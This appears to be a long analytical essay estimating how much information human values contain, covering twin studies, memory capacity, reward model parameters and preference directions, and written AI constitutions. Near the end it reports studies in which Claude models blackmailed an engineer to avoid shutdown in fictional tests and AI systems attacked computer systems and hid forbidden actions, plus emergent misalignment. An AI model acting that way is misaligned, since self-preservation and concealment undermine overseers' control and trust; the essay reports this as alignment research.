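According to shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, people learn most of their values, starting from crude innate rewards. Miller calls this a relatively blank-slate view, and his main objection is that it conflicts with behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences affect behaviour. He cites evidence that political values are about 40% heritable, and that food preferences, religiosity, vegetarianism and attitudes to dishonesty are heritable to some degree. A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49%.

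Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for. It doesn't measure how much of the trait comes from genes. The genome specifies that people have ten fingers, but most of the variation in finger number comes from accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. Similarly, a drive that everybody has to the same degree adds nothing to the variation in values, so it doesn't affect their heritability, however many bits it takes to describe.

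A high heritability also does not mean that many bits are involved. If a trait follows a normal distribution and has heritability h², a person's genes can supply at most ½ log2(1/(1 − h²)) bits about it. At a heritability of 40%, this is 0.37 bits. Even a thousand values that varied independently would come to only 370 bits, or 46 bytes, per person. This counts only the genetic information about how far someone differs from the average, and leaves out the average itself.

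Heritability also depends on the environment. Height is highly heritable within most populations, yet average height rose in many countries as people ate better. Similarly, the values of Stone Age people could have been as heritable as ours even if culture accounted for all of the difference between their values and ours.

The evidence doesn't refute shard theory either. If people differ genetically in how anxious they are or how much they enjoy novelty, they will draw different lessons from similar experiences, and some will end up more conservative. Their politics would then be heritable without any gene that specifies political views. The twin studies count against the idea that parents instil most of their children's values. Miller describes the influence of shared family environment as typically negligible, though *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an online essay, attributes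 17% of the variation to it in the same analysis. The remaining third includes chance, measurement error and experiences that siblings don't share, so it could include a good deal of learning.

### How much can a person learn in a lifetime?

The brain's storage capacity gives the loosest upper bound on learned values. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) multiplies 10^14 synapses by about 5 bits each to get roughly 50 terabytes, but considers this a vast overestimate because it assumes that every possible combination of connections would make a working brain. Synapses may also be the wrong thing to count. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites evidence that most of the spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus last about two weeks, while memories can last a lifetime.

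Zheng and Meister get a tighter bound from the rate at which people take in information. They estimate this rate at about 10 bits per second from tasks with a definite right answer. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and English text has about one bit of entropy per character because much of it is predictable, so the typist processes about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, contestants study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took 5.5 seconds to absorb an arrangement specified by 65 bits, which is about 12 bits per second. People who memorise random binary digits for five minutes take in about 5 bits per second, and a champion at memorising packs of cards reached nearly 18.

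A person who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3×10^10 bits, or just under 4 GB. Zheng and Meister describe this as the pace of a card champion, but the champion's actual rate would give 7 GB. Both totals are many times the 80 MB of the functional genome, so the genome doesn't limit what a person ends up knowing or caring about.

The rate counts only information that matters for the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key adds information but pressing the same key harder doesn't. Neuroscientists have objected that this leaves out most of what the brain does. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought unconscious processes such as walking could have much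 higher rates. Xie and Alanwar accept the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice, and even there it is rough, since they give 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. At 40 bits per second for 16 hours a day, the total over 70 years is still only about 7 GB.

For values, unconscious learning is the more serious worry, because people may pick up tastes and prejudices without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens that grew up seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens had learned that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows that a visible change in the brain can reflect very little information, but not that all unconscious learning is like this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that the brain must take in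 far more. He reasons that a person has 10^14 synapses and lives for only about 10^9 seconds, so the brain needs something like 10^5 constraints per second, which only perception can supply. But his argument is about learning to perceive and predict the world, and most of that learning would be the same in people with very different values.

People forget much of what they take in. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much they keep. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* explains that he measured the functional capacity of memory directly, so he didn't have to guess which synapses store information. His subjects read 180 words a minute and retained about 0.4 bits per word, or 1.2 bits per second. Picture recognition tests gave 2.3 bits per second. Over 70 years of waking hours, these rates add up to 1.8 and 3.4 billion bits. Using a typical rate of 2 bits per second and allowing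 for forgetting, he got 1.4 billion bits, or 175 MB. A separate estimate based on word knowledge gave 0.5 billion bits.

Another well-known experiment fits this range. Participants looked at 10,000 photographs for five seconds each over five days, and their later recognition scores suggested that they remembered about 6,600. At Landauer's estimate of 10 to 14 bits per item, this is 66,000 to 92,000 bits in 50,000 seconds, or 1.3 to 1.8 bits per second. Piotr Wozniak's flashcard data similarly suggest that ten minutes of review a day for 80 years would fix at most 240,000 items in memory, which is 240 MB even at a generous kilobyte each.

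Landauer's figure of about 10^9 bits is a better upper bound on learned values than 4 GB, since a value can hardly guide someone without leaving a trace in memory. However, he counted only what people could show they remembered, so his tests of reading and pictures may have missed things like a habit of distrust. The figure is also far too high as an estimate of values alone, because it includes memories of faces, routes, recipes and film plots.

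### Could one count values as one counts words?

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) make a more careful estimate for language, which is one part of what people learn. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, they calculate the information learned at each of five levels of language as a learner's uncertainty before learning English minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

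| What an adult has learned | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits | 750 |
| The sound of each word | 40,000 words at 10 bits | 400,000 |
| The meaning of each word | 40,000 words at 300 bits | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 words at 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 111 textbook sentences | 697 |
| Total | | 12.5 million |

The estimated total for language is about 1.6 MB, with a range from 99 KB to 5 MB. The grammar estimate comes from counting the possible ways to group the words in each sentence. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 groupings, so knowing the right one provides about 14 bits of information. The estimate for the sounds of words comes from measuring how hard it is to predict each sound from those before it.

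Word meanings account for 96% of the total and are the least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi treat each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space, taking the number of dimensions from earlier studies of how words relate. They count ½ log2(R/r) bits per dimension, where R is the spread of the whole space and r is the spread of one word's meaning. Using values of R and r estimated from a database of English nouns, they get about one bit per dimension. The standard formula for normal distributions gives log2(R/r), twice as much, so their best guess should be about 3 MB, which is within their upper bound.

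The most useful part of their work for studying values is an experiment on word frequency. They asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of the answers were right. We would expect that accuracy if people sorted words into about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. In a similar experiment, people could be asked which of two things is worse. There would be no answer key, but repeating the questions a month later could show how many levels of badness people consistently tell apart.

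If people had a four-level attitude, from very bad to very good, to each of 40,000 concepts, the total would be 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. A single scale is too crude, though, because a thing may be frightening, disgusting, embarrassing or sacred, and these feelings lead to different behaviour. Ten separate scales would take 100 kilobytes. Attachments to particular people, places and songs would add another 25 kilobytes if someone had 10,000 of them at 20 bits each.

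On these assumptions, learned attitudes contain about as much information as innate drives. This estimate covers only how people feel about things. Including knowledge of what those things are would add most of the information about word meanings and raise the total to a few megabytes.

Attitudes also depend on context. Most people disapprove of lying but not of lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. 40,000 concepts form 800 million pairs, and a separate 2-bit attitude to each pair would take 200 MB. That is more than Landauer thought people remember altogether, so people must work out most of these judgements from a much smaller set of attitudes and rules rather than learn them one by one. A count of learned values should measure the length of that set.

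The word-by-word method doesn't find that length, because it adds up items as if they were independent. Mollica and Piantadosi deal with this for grammar by choosing sentences that share as little structure as possible. Doing the same for values seems hard, since someone who hates cruelty to dogs almost certainly hates cruelty to cats. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* notes that researchers can often reduce many questions about people to a few underlying factors. The method also assumes that the learner starts with no preferences, whereas babies already like sweet things. Both points suggest that 100 kilobytes is too high for the attitudes themselves, unless people have many more of them than there are words.

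A record of everybody's learned attitudes would take up 800 terabytes, at 100 kilobytes for each of 8 billion people. That is far more than the highest published estimate for human values, but the record would probably compress well. In one Twitter study, researchers could extract much of the information in a person's tweets from the tweets of the accounts that person interacted with.

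## What do the parameter counts of reward models measure?

Researchers can't read a person's attitudes directly from the brain, so counts of learned values depend on guesses about concepts and scales. Artificial neural networks are easier to measure because a file of known size holds all their parameters. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of several AI outputs people prefer. If it predicts well, its file contains a working description of some human preferences, and the file's size is an upper bound on the length of that description. These preferences are narrow, since they concern only chatbot answers.

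### How a reward model works

Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. For each token it reads, the model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. Its final layer turns the hidden state into a prediction. As Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WorldPM*, developers typically replace this layer with a much smaller one that turns the hidden state of the last token into a single score:

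r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ(x, y) is the hidden state after the model has read both, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state.

People then compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

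P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts w, and usually all the other parameters too, to raise the probability of the choices people made. Developers can use the finished model to train a chatbot or to pick the highest-scoring of several answers a chatbot writes.

### Sizes and scores

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3 and Llama 3 language models and using up to 40 million ranked pairs. They tested the models on seven benchmarks, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses their comparison as its reference for one of these, RM-Bench. In RM-Bench, a model has to pick the better of two answers even when length or formatting favours the worse one, and guessing gets 50%. Another benchmark, RewardBench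 2, has 1,865 test samples and mainly requires a model to pick the best of four answers, where guessing gets 25%, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 68.3 | 78.7 | 75.2 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 | 4 billion | 75.5 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
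| Skywork, from Qwen3 | 8 billion | 78.2 | 82.6 | 79.3 |
| Skywork, from Llama | 1 billion | 64.3 | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Skywork, from Llama | 3 billion | 74.7 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| Skywork, from Llama | 8 billion | 84.1 | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| INF-ORM, an earlier model from Llama | 70 billion | 76.5 | 75.4 | 73.8 |

The eighth Skywork model also has 8 billion parameters, and with extra training data it reached an average of 88.6.

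In the Qwen3 series, cutting the number of parameters by a factor of 13 lowers the average score by 8.4 points. In the Llama series, an 8-fold cut lowers it by 13.5 points. The loss varies widely between tests. On the easy part of RM-Bench, where the better answer is also better presented, the smallest Qwen3 model scores 90.3 and the largest 91.9. On the hard part, where the worse answer is better presented, the scores are 54.8 and 70.1, so the smallest model does little better than chance. The smallest loss on any of the seven benchmarks is 5.3 points, on PPE Preference, which consists of real users' choices between chatbot answers.

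An older and simpler result suggested that size matters less. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted accuracy with

0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10^11) + 0.015 log(D/(8×10^4)),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples. If the logarithms are natural, going from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion costs only 1.8 points. The formula described a single dataset on helpfulness, though. On a second dataset, performance changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted.

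Parameter count also predicts accuracy poorly when other things vary. The Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters has a higher average than INF-ORM, which is 41 times its size. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained reward models from Qwen3 and reports RewardBench 2 scores of 29.0 at 0.6 billion parameters, 37.2 at 1.7 billion, 53.2 at 8 billion and 74.4 at 32 billion. The smallest Skywork model scores higher than the 8-billion-parameter model in that series. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared reward models of similar size built from different language models and found gaps of up to about 14%.

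Specialised models can be smaller still. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes reward models for computer code with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which score 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 on RM-Bench. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports that models with 400 million parameters compete at judging reasoning and safety with models over 175 times larger.

### From parameters to bits

The estimate of 8 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters assumes 8 bits per parameter. The same model takes 16 GB at 16 bits and 32 GB at 32 bits. It behaves roughly the same at all three sizes, so the larger files must include bits that hardly affect its behaviour. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that some language models keep much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per parameter, which would be under 2 GB for this model.

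Morris and colleagues also measured how much information a parameter can hold. They trained small language models from scratch on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log2(2,048) = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict a sequence only by memorising it. If a model gives a sequence the probability p, a compression program can use the model to encode that sequence in log2(1/p) bits. If the encoding takes 300 bits instead of 704, the model has stored 404 bits about the sequence.

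With more sequences, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at an amount proportional to the model's size. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits at 16-bit precision, or 3.65 per parameter. The average over models was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%.

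At 3.6 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. This extrapolates far beyond the capacity experiments, whose largest model had about 20 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work as 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.78 bits using random labels and a different kind of transformer. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, got 3.95 bits when they updated every parameter of a small pretrained model. Together, these estimates give a range of 0.8 to 4 GB for 8 billion parameters.

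Capacity is the most that training has managed to store, which is a poor guide to what a particular model contains. Tan and colleagues found that a small add-on can store as much when attached to a network with random, frozen parameters as when attached to a pretrained one, provided that training can also adjust the scale of the outputs. A model's contents are also mostly not memorised text. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues use as an example was trained on about 7 TB of text, roughly 2,000 times its estimated capacity. In their experiments, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that passages share.

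### What else the parameters hold

The 3.6 GB figure overstates the size of the preferences, because nearly all the parameters come from the language model and hold what it learned about grammar, geography, programming and medicine before any preference training. Developers set the number of parameters when they choose the language model, so the 8 billion is not an estimate of how complicated preferences are.

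Reward models need much of this knowledge to judge answers. Someone who prefers correct proofs still needs some mathematics to identify them, and current benchmarks test a lot of this kind of knowledge. PPE Correctness, for example, uses 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, from mathematics, science, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. A larger reward model may score higher because it has learned more mathematics, without having a stronger preference for correct proofs than a smaller one.

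Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as the preferences. Larger models were better at spotting deliberate flaws in answers and at recognising correct ones, but their scores on tests of subjective preference showed no trend with size. This could mean that even the smallest model had enough parameters to represent people's tastes. But Wang and colleagues suggest that some subjective tests favour long or richly formatted answers, while larger models become more neutral about style. In that case the lack of a trend would be partly due to a fault in the tests. The small loss on PPE Preference in the Skywork series fits either explanation.

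It is difficult to isolate the preferences by counting only what preference training changed, because the original language model already has leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, all from the Llama or Gemma families, score single words as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models from Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about personal achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and models from Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In one case the same developer had trained a model from each family on the same preference data, and the Gemma model's top answers were variations of "Love" while the Llama model's were variations of "Freedom".

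Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models before any preference training. They also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference lasted through training. So counting the whole model includes a great deal that isn't about values, but counting only what preference training changed leaves out values the model picked up from ordinary text.

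### The change, the adapter and the output layer

Storing the change that preference training makes to every parameter takes as much space as storing the model, but the changes probably contain far less information than that. If the decoder already has the language model, the training program and the pairs of answers, each label adds at most one bit, so the 26 million labels in Skywork's main training set add at most 3.3 MB.

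The amount of information in a change also depends on how developers train the model. Tan and colleagues taught a model three-digit addition in two ways, by showing it correct answers and by rewarding it for answering correctly. At the same accuracy, the model that was shown answers stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as the rewarded model. It also stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets that the researchers had planted in the data, while the rewarded model stored none. Some of the bits in a change may therefore be unrelated to the skill the model learned, and the same could be true when a model learns preferences.

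A low-rank adapter is a restricted change with far fewer numbers. The usual method, LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + (a/r)BA,

where r is the rank and a is a fixed scale. If W has d_in columns and d_out rows, the adapter needs r(d_in + d_out) numbers. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 change to it takes only 8,192 numbers. Adapting all seven weight matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes 2.6 million numbers at rank 1 and 42 million at rank 16. Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 2.5 bits per number for rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models and 3.4 for rank-16 adapters on much smaller ones.

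The smallest option is to leave the language model as it is and train only the output layer, w. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so w has 4,096 weights and takes 8 KB at 16 bits per weight.

| Part of an 8-billion-parameter reward model | Numbers | Size at 16 bits each | Size at measured capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 3.6 GB |
| Full change from preference training | 8 billion | 16 GB | up to 4 GB |
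| Rank-16 adapter | 42 million | 84 MB | 18 MB |
| Rank-1 adapter | 2.6 million | 5.2 MB | 0.7–0.8 MB |
| Output layer | 4,096 | 8 KB | not measured |

The adapter rows show only how much capacity an adapter would have. Nobody has shown that a rank-1 adapter is enough for a good reward model of this size, but some evidence is encouraging. Tan and colleagues cite a finding that LoRA can match full training when it adapts enough layers, and *Tiny Reward Models* found that a related method worked particularly well for judging reasoning.

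Training only the output layer works to some extent. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes a reward model made this way from Llama3-8B and calls the strategy simple but competitive. An output layer trained on top of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 75.9% on the original RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. The best Skywork model, with all its parameters trained, scored 97.8%. A few kilobytes therefore capture about half of the possible improvement over guessing, though the two models also differ in their starting point and training data. These kilobytes are a conditional description, because they are useless without the billions of parameters that compute the hidden state.

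### Experiments that find few directions

The Gemma-2-9B result comes from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They treat a preference as a direction in the space of hidden states. An answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along that direction. Ordinary training finds one direction for everybody, but they look for several.

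Luo and colleagues ran 550,000 pairs of answers through a frozen model and subtracted the hidden state of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as an output layer. They tested the first 100 directions, out of 2,048 for a small Gemma model and 4,096 for Llama3-8B.

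The first direction scored about as well on RewardBench as a conventionally trained output layer, with 73.5% against 73.3% for Gemma and 86.9% against 86.2% for Llama. Other directions were better at judging particular qualities. In the Gemma model, the best single direction identified the more humorous answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the trained layer. Picking the best of 100 directions after seeing their scores exaggerates the gain, but luck alone would not produce one this large. Most of the good directions were among the first 40.

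The researchers also combined the 100 directions, weighting each by how well it fitted five examples of a given quality. Average accuracy over five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, rose from 71.4% to 90.0% for Gemma and from 84.4% to 93.1% for Llama. For Gemma, 100 random directions weighted the same way reached 84.8%. Nearly three quarters of Gemma's gain therefore came from having many directions and a few examples to weight them by, and the rest came from PCA.

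The models in these tests were already reward models, so earlier preference training had shaped their hidden states. When Luo and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B instead, the combined directions scored 83.0% on RewardBench and 79.6% on the five qualities, compared with 75.9% and 74.6% for one trained layer.

The derivation used to justify PCA doesn't work. It concludes that the trained direction w satisfies cΣw = 2λw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences and λ is positive, which would make w one of the PCA directions. But c is −1/4 and Σ has no negative eigenvalues, so only w = 0 satisfies the equation. The experiments are separate evidence, but the derivation gives no theoretical reason to expect PCA to find the directions people care about.

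In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) looked for the effects of training inside a model by comparing Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chaudhury ran the same text through both models, copied one layer's hidden states from the tuned model into the original, and measured how much more strongly the original then favoured the higher-ranked answer. The effect was greatest in the middle layers. When Chaudhury regressed the effect on the distance between the two models' hidden states, only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient. That coefficient was negative, so larger differences went with smaller effects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the differences at that layer produce good behaviour.

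Chaudhury then copied only the four largest components of the tuned model's hidden states at one layer. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the complete hidden states. According to the text, the four components account for about 15% of the variance, but a table gives a ratio of 0.986. If the true share is 98.6%, copying them should have nearly the same effect as copying the complete hidden states. The test also covers only one pair of models, and the tuned model had learned to follow instructions in general as well as to give answers that people prefer.

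Even a striking result would not give a small bit count. Four directions of 2,048 numbers take 16 KB at 16 bits per number, but they do not replace preference training, because the experiment also needs the tuned model to compute how far each token's hidden state lies along each direction.

### Is goodness one direction?

*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* cites both experiments as evidence that a low-dimensional space captures most of the variation in what people prefer. A commenter on the essay adds evidence from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one bad thing, such as write faulty code, also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. Researchers have often been able to control this behaviour with one or a few directions in the model's hidden states. The commenter concludes that an extremely small subspace underlies a model's understanding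 of morality.

Another commenter replies that this isn't evidence of a short description. The direction shows where the model's current thoughts fall on a scale of goodness that it has already learned, but the numbers in the direction don't describe the scale. Models probably also have only one or a few directions for "elephant", but a single 16-bit number couldn't explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them.

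The objection is correct about description length. A direction takes 8 KB in a model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so the message to the alien would be longer than one number but no more informative. If one rotated the space of hidden states and adjusted the weights to compensate, the model would behave the same way, but the old list of numbers would point at something else. The 8 KB therefore specifies the direction only for someone who already has the model, and it leaves out the bits in the model itself. The number of directions doesn't indicate how complicated a concept is either. A model could have one direction for elephants and another for the number seven, although an elephant takes much longer to describe.

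The first commenter largely accepts this and says that the model's conception of goodness must be in the weights that the direction acts on, but still expects fewer than ten components to explain most of the variation in how good people think actions are. Luo and colleagues found that combining directions kept improving accuracy up to about 100, which suggests a larger number. Accuracy on ordinary chat depended mainly on the first few directions, while accuracy on safety judgements depended fairly evenly on most of the 100.

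Another comment in the discussion grants that each dimension may have a long description, but not an arbitrarily long one. The model's size limits the length, and a smaller reward model gives a tighter limit. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters holds about 270 MB, and a model with 400 million would hold 180 MB. Those totals include English, arithmetic and general knowledge, and nobody has measured what fraction of the weights a model uses to represent goodness.

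## How few bits can specify values to a system that already models people?

One can treat a whole language model, M, as given and ask how much more information it needs to specify human values, V. This quantity is the conditional complexity K(V|M), and using it is one way to avoid separating the model's idea of goodness from everything else it has learned. AI developers face this question in practice because they start with a model trained on a great deal of text about people. They don't have to explain grief to a model that can already predict what a widow will write to her sister, but they do have to indicate which of the many things the model can predict should guide its actions.

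### Counting labels

A reward model gets this information from labels, which record people's choices between two answers. A label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, and N labels can distinguish at most 2^N sets of preferences. The labels on the 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers that Wang and colleagues used in 2025 therefore contain at most 15 million bits, or 1.9 MB.

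The labels probably contribute much less than that, because voters disagree and make mistakes. If one label in four, at random, goes against what the site's readers would settle on after a proper discussion, each label carries only 0.19 bits about the settled preference, and all 15 million carry about 350 kilobytes. Labels are also redundant, since after a thousand votes for working code over broken code, another such vote adds almost nothing.

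The labels, however, are only part of the dataset. If a question and its two answers run to 2,000 characters, 15 million of them take up 30 GB, or nearly 4 GB when compressed to one bit per character, which is still about 2,000 times as much as the labels. Most of this text has little to do with preferences, but some of it can define a preference that the label only indicates. Luo and colleagues, for example, used five pairs of answers to work out how a reward model should judge a quality such as humour. Five labels carry at most five bits, which is hardly enough to explain humour. The rest of the information came from the reward model and from the text of the pairs, in which one answer was funnier than the other.

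Choosing the pairs conveys information too. Someone who searches a million candidates for the pair that best illustrates a point supplies about 20 bits before anyone labels it. So N bits is an upper bound on the information the labels add for a learner that already has the text, but not on the information in the whole dataset.

### Written specifications

A developer can also write down what it wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, its family of AI models. Sibarium (2026), in *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'*, reports that the January 2026 version is 84 pages long. At 1,500 to 2,000 characters a page, that is 126 to 168 kilobytes of plain text. An ordinary compression program would reduce it to perhaps a third of that size. A good language model, at one bit per character, would compress it to 16 to 21 kilobytes.

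At 21 kilobytes, the compressed constitution is a little shorter than the 30 kilobytes of compressed pseudocode for the hypothalamus, but the pseudocode describes what makes a person hungry or cold, while the constitution describes how an AI model should behave. They also need different decoders. Anthropic says the constitution uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text went into its training. The company also mentions other guidance and training, which it wants to be consistent with the constitution, so it supplies more than these 21 kilobytes.

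Principles can also be inferred from labels. Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model propose short principles that might explain a set of human choices, then keeps the ones that best allow a model to reproduce those choices. This treats the principles as a compressed version of the labels, so one can check whether they save any bits. Suppose a list of principles is 300 characters long and takes 300 bits. If a model using the list predicts 70% of the labels correctly, recording the labels takes 0.88 bits each instead of one. This saves 0.12 bits per label, so the list saves more bits than it takes up only if there are more than about 2,500 labels. At 80% accuracy, the threshold is about 1,100 labels.

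For a small dataset, then, a few principles may be easier to read than the labels without being a shorter description of them. For a large dataset, the principles do shorten the description, but they leave 0.88 bits per label unexplained. Those bits may be noise or preferences that the principles missed.

### Whether a short text carries over to new situations

A short text specifies values only if the model applies it in situations the text doesn't mention. The best evidence on whether models do this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It addresses a failure in which Claude models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged a 22% misconduct rate across three such tests.

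The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and resisted it. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated the examples again with an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The most successful instruction, 77 words long, told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind, with 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

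A different dataset of only 3 million tokens performed equally well. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to get round oversight for a reasonable purpose, and the model gives advice. The test situations involve an AI acting by itself, so the training had to generalise from giving advice to acting. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on examples like the test did not improve results on separate audits.

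The conversations total three million tokens, or roughly 12 million characters, but they contain less information about values than their length suggests because Claude wrote them. The researchers divided the constitution into sections, had Claude invent a dilemma for each and draft an answer, and then had it rewrite the answer with the relevant section in view. Anyone who already had Claude could describe the dataset with the constitution, a few pages of instructions and a record of random choices that hardly matter. The rewriting was the important step, because without it the misconduct rate was 19%.

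This also suggests that the model didn't lack information about good behaviour. Given a section of the constitution, Claude Sonnet 4 could already write the answers that later improved its own conduct. The training made it act on something it could already describe. K(V|M) counts only the bits needed to produce a description, not what it takes to make a system follow it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents concerned blackmail. That rate is still high, and the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the tests covered a limited set of situations.

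Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who works on the team that studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team chose its current work partly because, in recent cases, Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods have not been enough.

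The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that a text of moderate length can improve behaviour in situations far from the training examples, while training on close copies of the test does not. Lindsey summarises how such efforts usually turn out, in models that are now more capable. Together they suggest that 20 kilobytes may be enough to tell a model what its developers want but not enough to make it behave that way everywhere.

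*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model that helps to explain when a few examples are enough. In the model, a firm or other trainer trains an agent in some situations and hopes it will behave well in the others. The agent does as trained in the situations the training covered. Elsewhere it acts on an adjusted bias, a compromise between its original bias and one that fits what it learned. If an employee is too lenient, for example, the firm should train for more strictness than it wants, because the employee will move only part of the way.

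The result depends on which biases are possible. If the agent can only be lenient or strict to some degree, training in a few situations settles its behaviour in all of them. If any pattern of bias is possible, Gao and Wolitzky find that the benefit of training no longer carries over to untrained situations. We would expect this from counting bits, because a few examples can select from a short list of possible characters but not from a list of every conceivable one. A model trained on human text presumably has something closer to the short list, though that doesn't guarantee that the right character is on it or that training will find it.

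### A library about looking after people

The largest estimate for a system that already models people is 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, from *Kolmogorov complexity of human values*. The post estimates how much information an AI would need before people could trust it with a task such as curing cancer without killing or silencing anyone. It assumes that the AI has a language model that it can query about how a person kept in certain conditions would feel.

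The estimate rests on analogies. A zookeeper might need ten books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, each a thousand pages long, to look after one species, or about 100 MB in total. According to the post, a handful of good books, perhaps 10 MB, can make a noticeable difference to how parents raise a child, and everything parents know about the subject is, at a guess, about ten times as much. The upper figure is the size of the library of 10,000 books, 100 GB or as much as a terabyte with illustrations.

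These sizes are larger than text alone would need. A thousand pages of 3,000 characters take 3 MB at one byte per character, or about 375 kilobytes at one bit per character. At the lower rate, twenty books of that length would take 7.5 MB, and 10,000 would take just under 4 GB. Much of the rest is pictures, and most of the bits in a photograph of a sprained ankle describe light and skin rather than the injury.

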